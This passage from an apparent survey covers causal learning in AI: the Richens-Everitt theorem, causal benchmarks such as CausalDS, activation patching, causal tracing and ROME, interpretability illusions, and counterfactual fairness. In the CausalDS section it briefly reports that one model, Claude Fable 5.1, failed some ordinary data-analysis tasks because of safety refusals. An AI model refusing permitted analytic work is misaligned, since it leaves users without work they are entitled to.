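These experiments show that a network can acquire causal knowledge without being given a causal model. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently adaptable agent must have acquired such knowledge.

Their theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision, possibly after seeing some of the variables in its environment, and earns a reward that depends on the decision and the environment. Someone may interfere with the environment beforehand by changing the values of variables, and the agent knows what the interference was. The theorem has three main conditions:

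- The agent chooses well under every such interference with any variable, including those it cannot see, and under random mixtures of them.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The decision does not change the parts of the environment that affect the reward.

For almost all such tasks, the agent's decisions are then enough to work out the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the reward. If the agent falls short of the best possible reward by at most δ, its decisions give an approximate model. This model may miss weak arrows, and its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

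The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. In the two coin models, suppose an agent earns a point for guessing Y correctly. It knows that someone will set X to 1 with probability q and will otherwise set Y to 0. In the second model, the probability that Y is 1 is then 0.75q, so the best guess switches from 0 to 1 when q passes 2/3. In the first model, the probability is 0.5q, which never exceeds 0.5, so the agent never has a reason to switch. An observer who sees the guess change at q = 2/3 can calculate that P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.5 ÷ (2/3) = 0.75, which passive records could not have revealed.

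Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to choose well under these interventions. They conclude that robust agents need causal models, as had been conjectured, whatever the agents' architecture or training.

The theorem strongly supports causal theory as a description of what an adaptable agent knows. It gives engineers much less guidance, because it applies equally to an agent whose designer knows nothing about causal graphs. If ordinary training produces an agent that copes with all these shifts, the agent already has the causal knowledge and nobody needs to add it. The theorem shows that an observer could reconstruct a causal graph from enough of the agent's decisions, but not that the agent contains anything resembling one. Richens and Everitt carried out this reconstruction for 1,000 simulated environments with two hidden binary variables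 each.

They add that an incentive to learn a causal model does not ensure that training will produce one, because no agent can learn a model that its training data leave undetermined. Suppose a disease causes a symptom, and a program learns to diagnose the disease from a large table of cases. The table does not show whether the disease causes the symptom or the reverse, so without further assumptions no algorithm can guarantee good diagnoses under every change in the frequency of the disease or the symptom. This limits domain generalization, but most engineers want a far weaker guarantee than the one it rules out. Ordinary models did well in Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks because the new environments differed only moderately from the old ones.

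The 2024 theorem also does not cover tasks in which an agent's actions affect the conditions that determine its reward, such as driving a car or playing a game. Richens and Everitt expected that the proof could be extended to these tasks.

### Causal parrots and CLadder

By 2023, language models were doing well on tests of causal knowledge, and researchers disagreed about how to interpret the scores. Moritz Willig and colleagues argued that the models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data" and would not generalize. That year, Matej Zečević, Willig and colleagues gave this criticism its popular name in *Causal Parrots*. A model could answer that smoking causes cancer because the claim appears in many documents, without being able to work out an effect that no document describes.

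Lampinen and colleagues offered some early evidence against the strong version of this charge. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word, a few examples of experiments with explanations. It could then apply the same intervention strategy to new cases.

CLadder, a benchmark that Zhijing Jin and colleagues published in 2023, tested formal reasoning instead of remembered facts. Its questions cover all three of Pearl's levels and come from templates built on a fixed set of small causal graphs. Every question has an answer, which software computes from the underlying causal model, and the prompt supplies the probabilities needed to calculate it. CLadder is therefore closer to a textbook exercise than to the work of an analyst, who starts with a table of data and is unsure whether the question can be answered.

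### CausalDS

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) introduced a test much closer to that work. For each scene, a program draws an SCM and generates a table of data from it, and a language model writes a story that fits the causal graph. In one scene, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability, which nobody has measured, affects both the decision to irrigate and the erosion. The model under test gets the story and the data but not the SCM, and it can write and run code.

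The model is supposed to abstain when the data and graph do not determine an answer. DoWhy checks whether they determine an average effect, and another program, y0, does the same for counterfactuals using algorithms by Shpitser and Pearl. In the irrigation scene, the average effect is not identifiable because permeability is unmeasured.

Leban and colleagues gave 12 models a realistic exam of 100 tasks and a hard exam of 200. Each model took both exams three times. The hard exam has noisier measurements and more questions about identification and effects. The table shows results for eight of the models on tasks marked simply right or wrong. The abstention columns cover tasks where the model abstained or should have.

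| Model | Realistic exam, all | Realistic exam, abstention | Hard exam, all | Hard exam, abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 95.8% | 90.4% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 60.4% | 65.2% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 72.5% | 69.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 59.2% | 64.5% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 48.0% | 83.9% | 83.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 45.8% | 73.0% | 67.2% |
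| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 52.1% | 85.4% | 84.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 29.1% | 47.4% | 35.2% |

The other four models scored between 66% and 77% on the realistic exam. Claude Fable 5.1 failed some tasks on that exam because of safety refusals, whereas for the hard exam Leban and colleagues screened out the scenes it refused.

The models read the causal graph out of a story exactly right in 606 of 612 attempts. On the realistic exam, most of them also answered nearly all the answerable right-or-wrong questions correctly. They differed mainly in how well they abstained, since several that did well on answerable questions recognized only about half of the unanswerable ones.

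The most common mistake was to claim that an effect was identifiable when it wasn't, usually because the scene contained an instrument such as the irrigation subsidy. Economists routinely estimate effects from instruments by adding assumptions that a graph cannot express, for example that irrigation affects every field equally. Such an answer is wrong under the rules of CausalDS, which allow only what the graph implies, but it may reflect standard practice in economics.

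The ranking was different on the hard exam's overall score, which includes numerical estimates. GLM 5.3 came first, and GPT-6 Astra came fourth because its uncertainty intervals were poor. Every model's 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. In about three quarters of the misses, the estimate was good but the interval was too narrow.

Pearl's levels did not predict difficulty. On the realistic exam, counterfactual tasks were the easiest of the three kinds, partly because many only required judging whether a quantity was identifiable. The hierarchy theorem ranks questions by the information needed to answer them, and a question that needs more information is not necessarily harder for a model that has it.

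CausalDS is good evidence that current models do more than repeat their training data, because its scenes are newly generated and changing the story and variable names around the same problem hardly affected the results. CausalDS does not show that the models would find the right graph in a real study, where no story lists the causes.

### What the benchmarks owe to the theory

CausalDS depends on the formal theory at every stage. Structural causal models produce the data, and identification algorithms determine which questions can be answered. Without those algorithms, Leban and colleagues could not have marked the abstention tasks, which separated the models most on the realistic exam. In their real-world sources, 99.6% of the cases were identifiable, so collecting questions from published research would have supplied few of these tasks, and they had to set a quota of unanswerable scenes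 by hand.

CLadder also takes its questions and answers from formal causal models, as do UniCo and CausaLab, two newer benchmarks that Leban and colleagues describe. UniCo has 18 types of question about randomly drawn causal models, and in CausaLab an agent chooses experiments to uncover a hidden SCM. InterveneBench instead tests the design of studies in real social settings and uses no predefined graphs or equations.

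The models tested on CausalDS are general-purpose language models with ordinary data-analysis software, and the test software has no built-in causal graph. Their training text very probably includes explanations of the back-door criterion and d-separation, as well as a good deal of econometrics. Some of their skill may therefore come from training on Pearl's writings rather than from a design based on them, but no published ablation has removed those texts to measure their effect.

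## Interventions inside neural networks

CausalDS tests a language model by comparing its answers with the correct ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal computations produce a model's answers, largely by changing something in the network and measuring the effect on the output. They take much of their vocabulary from causal inference.

### A system with nothing hidden

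A trained network is a structural causal model (SCM) whose equations are all available. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small one as

H₁ = f₁(X)

H₂ = f₂(H₁)

Y = f₃(H₂)

X is the input, Y is the output, and H₁ and H₂ are layers of activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. Only X is random, and its value determines the other three.

This removes most of the difficulties that analysts face with hospital records or advertising logs. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe networks as "completely closed and controlled systems". A researcher can read every variable, so no confounder stays hidden, and can set any variable to any value. Anyone with the weights can also compute counterfactuals by rerunning the network on the same sentence and changing one number each time. This is possible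 because the network's functions are in the code, whereas nobody knew the functions needed to answer the counterfactual question about the kidney-stone patient.

Interpretability researchers can experiment on a network directly, so they have little need for the do-calculus, whose purpose is to replace experiments that nobody can run. The definitions of interventions and of direct and indirect effects are more useful to them. A list of every weight and activation is a complete causal account of a network, but it is too long for a person to learn anything from, so the researchers' difficulty is finding a much shorter account that is still true.

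### Patching one pair of prompts

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, wanted to know which parts of the language model GPT-2 produce gender stereotypes. One of their prompts is "The nurse said that". As a measure of bias they used the ratio

y = P(he) / P(she)

for the next word. To find out how much of the bias passes through a particular neuron, a researcher makes three runs:

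1. Run the network on "The nurse said that". It gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y is 0.14.
2. Run it on "The man said that", and store the neuron's activation at the word "man". The probabilities are now 31.5% and 2.4%, so y is 13.1.
3. Run it on "The nurse said that" again, but overwrite the neuron's activation at "nurse" with the stored value. Let the later layers compute as usual, and record the new ratio.

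The first two runs give the total effect of changing the word, which multiplies y by more than 90. The third gives the indirect effect through the neuron:

indirect effect = y(nurse prompt, neuron at its "man" value) / y(nurse prompt) − 1

If the third run produced a ratio of 0.28, for example, the indirect effect would be 0.28/0.14 − 1 = 1, so changing this neuron alone would double the ratio. The direct effect is measured the other way around, with "man" in the prompt and the neuron held at its "nurse" value. Vig and colleagues averaged such effects over 2,873 prompts.

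Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a network into another. Its definitions come from mediation analysis, the fourth of Pearl's seven tools. In Pearl's 2001 example, a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin affects their recovery. To measure the drug's effect through aspirin alone, a patient who has not had the drug would have to take the amount of aspirin she would have taken if she had. No trial can arrange this for certain because nobody observes that amount, but in a network, researchers can record the corresponding activation during a second run.

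Vig and colleagues also patched attention heads, the components that move information between words. In the smallest standard GPT-2, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them. An untrained copy of the network showed almost no bias, so the bias came from training.

### The older practice of ablation

Researchers studied damaged systems to learn what their parts do long before the do(x) notation existed. In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca linked speech to a region of the brain that was damaged in a patient who could barely speak. In 1989 Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky defined the relevance of a unit in a neural network as the increase in error when the unit is removed. Interpretability researchers still do this and call it ablation, usually setting an activation to zero or to its average. In Pearl's notation, zeroing an activation h is do(h = 0), but the experiment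 doesn't depend on the notation, and researchers would almost certainly have intervened on networks without Pearl's work.

Patching is more informative than ablation. Zeroing a neuron can show that the network needs it, but not what information it carries. Patching replaces the neuron's value with its value from a second prompt, which tests whether the neuron carries whatever differs between the two prompts. Patching can also separate direct from indirect effects, which simple ablation does not do.

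The evidence of influence is unusually direct for these additions. Vig and colleagues put mediation analysis in their title and state that they follow Pearl's definitions. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which trains a network to have a chosen causal structure, credits the interventionist theories of Pearl and of Spirtes and colleagues. The evidence that causal graphs in particular had an influence is weaker, because Vig and colleagues also cite the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland, who had defined direct and indirect effects in 1992, and the definitions can be stated using only potential outcomes.

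Some later claims that causal theory unifies different methods are even weaker evidence of its influence because, as with reinforcement learning, a causal description added afterwards doesn't show where a method came from. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that ablation, patching and many other methods are special cases of one causal theory. One of these methods is LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to a complex model's behaviour on similar inputs. The paper acknowledges that LIME's inventors did not conceive it as a causal method.

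### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to look for the place where a model stores a fact. They cite both Pearl and Vig and colleagues for the method, which they call causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should continue with "Seattle". Tracing again takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt, and the researcher stores all its activations.
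2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle", so that the model probably gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back one clean activation.

Here the indirect effect is a difference in probability:

indirect effect = P(Seattle, restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activation at the last word-piece of the subject's name, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points.

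Meng and colleagues' next step does depend on the graph. Each layer of the model has an attention module and an MLP module, a small network that processes each position separately. To measure what Pearl calls path-specific effects, they cut the MLP modules out of the paths by freezing them at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, but freezing the attention modules did not have this effect. They concluded that MLP modules in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject.

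"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" introduced an editor called ROME to test whether causal tracing had found where the model stores facts. ROME treats an MLP weight matrix as a store of keys and values. It changes the matrix so that the key for "Space Needle" retrieves a value that makes the model say the tower is in Paris, while disturbing other stored pairs as little as possible. ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right place.

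*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit a fact in a model. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, it compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there. If tracing showed where to edit, the two would be positively correlated. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

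ROME scored above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the result held with other editors, models, data sets and measures of success. They also designed an editing task that closely resembles tracing, in which the editor must make the model give the true answer despite noise added to the subject. Tracing results were related to success on this task, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

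This effectively ablates the causal step, and editing works just as well without tracing each fact. Tracing may still correctly identify where information flows, because an edit can override a fact somewhere other than where the model stores it.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) also questions what ROME edits. Meng and colleagues had reported a pattern in their average results, but many traces of individual facts did not show it. ROME could make a model say that the capital of Canada is Rome, but its edits carried over poorly to synonyms and to the same relation stated in reverse. ROME appeared to change associations between particular words more than it changed knowledge.

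### Testing a whole algorithm

Patching a neuron shows that it affects the network's output. Causal abstraction is a method for establishing a stronger claim, that the network carries out a particular algorithm. Geiger and colleagues took the idea from causality research on when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a detailed one. In their 2021 paper, they illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. They hypothesize that the network first computes S = x + y, stores S at some location L, and then adds z.

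The test is an interchange intervention, which makes the same swap in the algorithm and in the network. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source:

1. In the algorithm, replace S = 3 with the source's value, 4 + 5 = 9. The output changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.
2. In the network, run the source input and copy the activations at L into a run on the base input.
3. Compare the outputs. If L holds x + y, the network also gives 12. If L held only x, it would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if L held the complete sum, it would give 15.

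Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the two outputs agree:

accuracy = pairs with matching outputs / pairs tested

If 83 of 100 pairs match, the accuracy is 0.83. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example of a network that can answer every ordinary question correctly and still fail this test. The test can therefore distinguish between algorithms that give the same answers.

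Causal abstraction gives less tidy results on trained networks. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, x, y and z, between 1 and 10 without mistakes. They found the three numbers stored separately up to layer 4 and only the total at layer 11. In between, an algorithm that adds x and y first fitted better than one that starts with x + z or y + z, but none of the three fitted all the inputs. They therefore propose describing the network with different algorithms for different inputs.

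The hypothesis that the network adds all three numbers at once scored perfectly at every layer because it specifies almost nothing about how the network works. Accuracy is therefore informative only when considered together with how specific the hypothesis is.

### A direction that carries nothing

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers patch a direction in the space of activations instead of a single neuron. *Finding Alignments* introduced distributed alignment search, which finds such directions by training a rotation of the activations until patching produces the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

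Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a search of this kind can mislead. Their smallest example has three hidden units and simply returns its input x:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The output depends on the input only through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

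We now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden units start at (1, 0, 1). Along that direction, the activations for the two inputs differ by (2, 2, 0), so the patch changes the units to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. Neither h₁ nor h₂ normally contributes to the output, but the patch uses the variation in h₁ to activate h₂.

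Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They gave the model unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something to someone. The model should continue with "Mary". Because the model relies partly on which name came first, they patched in activations from a sentence with the names in the other order to try to make it answer "John". In the table, 100% means the patch eliminated the model's average preference for the correct name, and more than 100% means it reversed that preference.

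| What they patched | Loss of preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| A whole MLP layer | −8% |
| One direction in that layer, found by search | 47% |
| The same direction, minus the part that cannot affect the output | 14% |
| One direction in the residual stream, found by search | 141% |
| The same direction, minus the part that the next components mostly ignore | 128% |

The residual stream is the running total of all the layers' outputs, which later layers read. The direction found there passed the check. The direction found in the MLP layer lost most of its effect when a part of it that does nothing on its own was removed, and patching the whole layer did not work at all. These results would be expected if the search had created a new pathway instead of finding an existing one.

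Makelov and colleagues also proved that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to the kind of edit ROME makes. ROME could therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the fact is stored there. This would explain what Hase and colleagues found.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is so broad that it includes explanations most people would accept. They attribute the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The first objection has some merit, and Makelov and colleagues concede part of it for the toy network, where a change of coordinates turns the misleading direction into the faithful one. In GPT-2, such a change would have to mix activations from separate components, so the distinction between the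 two directions is harder to dismiss. The two sides did not disagree greatly, and Geiger also co-wrote the conference version of the paper he was criticizing.

### Rival explanations and unnatural activations

A deeper problem is that several explanations can pass the same test. Suppose a layer of the adding network holds x, y and z as three numbers and has not added anything yet. A researcher who wants to find S = x + y can rewrite the layer as (x + y, y, z), which loses no information. With (1, 2, 3) as base and (4, 5, 6) as source, replacing the first entry gives (9, 2, 3). Converting back gives x = 9 − 2 = 7, so the network outputs 7 + 2 + 3 = 12, as the hypothesis predicts. The layer passes the test for x + y even though the rewriting did the addition, and a similar rewriting would let it pass for y + z.

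*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough non-linear rewriting can match any algorithm to a network. Perfect interchange accuracy would then be no evidence for one algorithm over another. Researchers can avoid this by allowing only simple rewritings, such as rotations, but that assumes that networks store their variables in a simple way. Geiger and colleagues deliberately left the choice of rewriting open in their 2023 paper because they feared that a linear restriction would exclude meaningful structures. Causal discovery has a very similar problem, because many models fit the data equally well unless researchers make an assumption that the data cannot supply.

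The adding example has a second flaw. If the base input is x = 1, y = 9 and the source input is x = 1, y = 1, the patch sets x + y to 2 but leaves y at 9. Together these values imply x = −7, which no permitted input would produce.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that this is common. All three popular kinds of intervention they examined, including distributed alignment search, pushed activations outside their natural range. They also give a geometric reason. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius r around zero. A patch that takes the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from zero and so outside the disc. With almost any other shape, enough patches will also produce a point outside it.

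Whether a departure from natural activations matters depends on the claim being made. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it has no effect on later layers, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. The illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe is pernicious. As a partial remedy, which they present as a first step, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the search to keep patched activations closer to natural ones. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the departures without lowering the accuracy of the patches.

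In an SCM, do(X = x) is defined for every value of x, however unusual. The theory therefore doesn't specify which values fairly test how a network normally works, so researchers have had to decide this themselves.

### The 2026 audit

Economists who claim a causal effect normally state the assumptions under which their data identify it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examines whether interpretability researchers do the same. Researchers can measure the effect of a given patch directly, but they need such assumptions to conclude from that effect that they have found the mechanism. Lin and Liu list three assumptions for activation patching: that the components studied include every relevant pathway, that the patch does not activate a dormant one, and that the chosen score captures the behaviour being studied.

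In the first part of the audit, one coder read 10 papers on four kinds of method. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a good score on some test, such as the effect of an ablation, as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true. Only two clearly distinguished the score from the assumptions, and both, including the one by Makelov and colleagues, were mainly critiques of existing methods.

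For the second part, two people coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. But they saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could hardly have found one, and this result adds little to the first. The coders also often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions. The number of papers that substituted a score for an assumption was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

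Lin and Liu chose the first 10 papers deliberately instead of at random, and they say the audit cannot show how common the problem is. Requiring a dedicated section is also strict, since a paper can discuss its assumptions elsewhere. The best support for their argument comes from cases where an unstated assumption later failed. Besides the subspace illusion, they cite work on sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a large set of features. Patrick Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, which counts against the assumption that such features are the network's basic units.

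They want authors to do five things:

- say in the abstract whether a claim is causal;
- name the strategy that identifies the effect;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section;
- test each core assumption, or say what would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions would change if it failed.

They say that potential outcomes or another approach would serve as well as Pearl's framework. If they are right, interpretability researchers adopted the operations and vocabulary of causal inference faster than its practice of stating assumptions.

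Asiaee makes a related complaint about statistics. Researchers typically run a few thousand patches and report one number, often after monitoring the results and changing the tests along the way. A standard bound shows that 738 tests, fixed in advance, are enough to estimate an accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Stopping when the result looks good invalidates that guarantee, so Asiaee supplies confidence intervals that remain valid with such stopping. Applied to explanations of the small GPT-2 and of digit classifiers, these intervals showed that some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

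### Who uses patching

Patching has spread beyond the groups that introduced it. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) applied it to software engineering. The study gave four open-weight language models short Python programs whose comments or names contradicted the code, such as "odd" where the code selected even numbers. The models often followed the misleading words. Abdelsalam and colleagues patched between matching and contradictory versions and traced the conflict from the altered words, through a few words in the middle of the prompt, to the position where the model gives its answer. They present this as a way to narrow down where to look, and hope it will eventually help detect such conflicts before they affect a program.

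In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field's uses for safety, including editing a model's knowledge, steering its behaviour and monitoring it. A section of their mathematical appendix covers the basics of causal inference, including necessity, sufficiency and causal abstraction. They warn that a partial or incorrect understanding of a model can create false confidence in its safety.

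## Counterfactuals in fairness, explanation and model evaluation

Activation patching changes one value inside a network and reruns it. Researchers also ask counterfactual questions about whole models, such as whether a bank's software would have lent to the same applicant had she belonged to another racial group. Answering this question requires equations describing how race affected the applicant's life, and nobody knows those equations. Other counterfactual questions concern only the software's behavior, so anyone who can run the software can check the answers.

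### A definition of fair prediction

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Let A be the protected attribute, such as race, X the other observed features, U the noise terms of an SCM and Ŷ the prediction. Then Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

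for every prediction y, every x and a, and every other value a′ that A could take. The subscript A←a′ means that a′ replaces the equation for A while the person's noise stays the same.

Suppose employers underpay one group, for whom A = 1, and that income in thousands is

X = 40 − 10A + U

A bank lends to anyone with an income of at least 35, so it refuses an applicant from the underpaid group who earns 32. Her noise term is U = 32 − 40 + 10 = 2, and with A set to 0 her income would have been 42, enough for the loan. The bank's rule is therefore unfair by this definition, although it doesn't use A. A rule that lends whenever U is at least 0 is fair, but the bank needs to know A to work out U, so hiding race from the software to prevent unfairness can cause it.

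The bank might reply that she has to repay the loan out of 32, not 42. Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence. In their loan example, prejudiced employers make one group more likely to be unemployed and therefore to default, so even a perfect forecast of default fails the test. Path-specific fairness is a looser criterion that lets the attribute influence the decision along some causal paths but not others. A bank could use it to permit effects that pass through income and forbid the rest, but somebody has to decide which paths are legitimate.

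Kusner and colleagues tested their definition on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from university grades and an entrance exam. They believed race and sex had influenced both scores, so a fair predictor could not use either score directly.

| Inputs to the predictor | Error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| Both scores, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Both scores only | 0.894 |
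| What remains of each score after subtracting the part that race and sex predict | 0.918 |
| An estimate of the student's underlying knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair predictors were about 5% to 6% less accurate than the ordinary ones. To check that the ordinary predictors were unfair, Kusner and colleagues had to assume that their own causal model of the students was true.

### Objections to the definition

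That assumption is hard to defend. Kusner and colleagues write that structural equations are in general unfalsifiable, even with experiments on every variable. The two accounts of the kidney-stone patient illustrated this problem. A bank and its critic could agree on all the data but choose different equations, and so disagree about whether a loan decision was fair.

A second objection is that nobody can set a person's race, so it is unclear what do(race) means. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that a user of the definition must choose which counterfactual worlds to consider, such as one where the applicant had different parents or one where the applicant had the same childhood but a different appearance. Kusner and colleagues answer that an intervention on race is shorthand for many narrower interventions, each of which may be possible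 even if all of them together are not. For example, experimenters randomize the names on job applications. This reply works well for an employer's perception of race, but much less well for the effect of race on lifetime income.

Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, questions whether the definition adds anything. Demographic parity requires only that the software approve equal shares of each group, which anyone can check without a causal model. In the lending example, if U has the same distribution in both groups, the fair rule lends to an equal share of each. Rosenblatt argues that counterfactual fairness always implies parity, and that trivial changes turn any rule that satisfies parity into a counterfactually fair one. Two simple methods were also fairer and more accurate than three existing counterfactual fairness algorithms on several data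 sets.

Ricardo Silva, who helped devise counterfactual fairness, rejects its equivalence to demographic parity in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). The two definitions do differ as stated. A bank that lent to the best-qualified half of one group and the worst-qualified half of the other would satisfy parity while treating individuals very differently. Counterfactual fairness also implies parity only if the protected attribute shares no common cause with the other variables. But Rosenblatt's experiments suggest that an engineer could often get the practical benefits of counterfactual fairness without drawing a causal graph.

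### When causal fairness becomes a lottery

The most damaging objection applies even when the causal model is known. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, imagined a college that sees only the race and test scores of its 100,000 applicants. Race affects schooling, and schooling affects both preparation and scores. The college wants its students to graduate and its class to be diverse. Counterfactual fairness then forces it to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their score. So does a path-specific version that forbids only the influence of race on scores through schooling.

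The proof starts with the kind of applicant who has the highest chance of admission, say 80%. Fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance over all the scores that such an applicant might have had as a member of the other race. No chance is above 80%, so the average can be 80% only if every one of those scores also gives an 80% chance. The same reasoning shows that every other applicant must have an 80% chance too. The college can't admit that many people, so it has to lower the chance for everyone equally.

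More generally, Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, policies meeting several causal criteria are strongly Pareto dominated, meaning there is another policy that every decision-maker in a broad class would prefer. In the college example, that policy produces more graduates and a more diverse student body.

The lending example does not require a lottery because discrimination lowers everyone's income by exactly 10. Each applicant has only one counterfactual income, so no averaging is needed, and setting the two groups' income thresholds 10 apart passes the test. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such constant effects exceptional, which seems right for the effect of race on test scores.

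Part of their criticism isn't specific to causal definitions, since they prove a similar result for equal error rates between groups, a standard non-causal criterion. The argument also won't persuade someone who values equal treatment for its own sake and accepts that fewer students will graduate as a result. But it is a strong reason not to adopt these criteria to help disadvantaged applicants, because the criteria can reduce how many of them are admitted.

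### FairPFN

*FairPFN* (2025) responds to the first objection, that nobody knows the graph. It adapts the training recipe of TabPFN, the network pretrained on invented tables:

1. Draw a random SCM with a yes-or-no protected attribute that has no causes of its own.
2. Generate a biased table from it.
3. Cut the arrows out of the protected attribute and generate the outcomes again.
4. Train the network to predict these fair outcomes from the biased table.

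FairPFN's training used about 1.5 million SCMs. The user then supplies a real table and identifies the protected column, but does not supply a causal graph. On the law-school data and on US census data, changing the protected attribute moved FairPFN's average prediction by less than 0.01, while accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary predictor. The researchers measured that change using causal graphs that others had assumed for the two data sets, so the evaluation still depends on untestable assumptions.

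FairPFN's assumptions about the world are now built into its data generator. The generator never produces data in which the protected attribute has causes of its own, and when the attribute does have such causes, FairPFN behaves like an ordinary classifier. It handles one binary attribute at a time, and on the law-school data its predictions became more strongly correlated with sex as it removed the effect of race. It also does not address the lottery problem, which arises even with a perfect causal model.

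Pretraining on ordinary tables generated from structural causal models does not reliably improve fairness. In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu and Khalil (2026) found that TabPFN, which is pretrained this way, improved fairness only moderately and inconsistently.

### Toolkits, audits and courts

Causal definitions of fairness are well established in the literature. Ferrara, Sellitto and colleagues, in *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning Engineering*, list ten common definitions of software fairness, two of them causal. But the best-known toolkits, Fairlearn (originally from Microsoft) and AI Fairness 360 (originally from IBM), mainly compare rates between groups, such as the share of each group that the software approves or wrongly rejects. New York City's mandatory audits of hiring software also compare selection rates, as does the American "four-fifths" guideline of 1978,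 which treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it is below 80% of the highest group's.

Courts come closer to a counterfactual. In some American discrimination cases, they ask whether an employer would have made the same decision had the person's race or sex been different. Lawyers did not need SCMs to ask this. They usually imagine changing only what the employer reacted to, while counterfactual fairness also changes the applicant's schooling and income. The FairPFN paper describes causal fairness metrics as aligned with the American doctrines of direct and indirect discrimination. This analogy comes from computer scientists and doesn't show that any court or regulator has adopted the metrics. Counterfactual fairness therefore reaches the grades of execution and difference in research, but there is little sign of its use elsewhere.

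### Explaining a prediction

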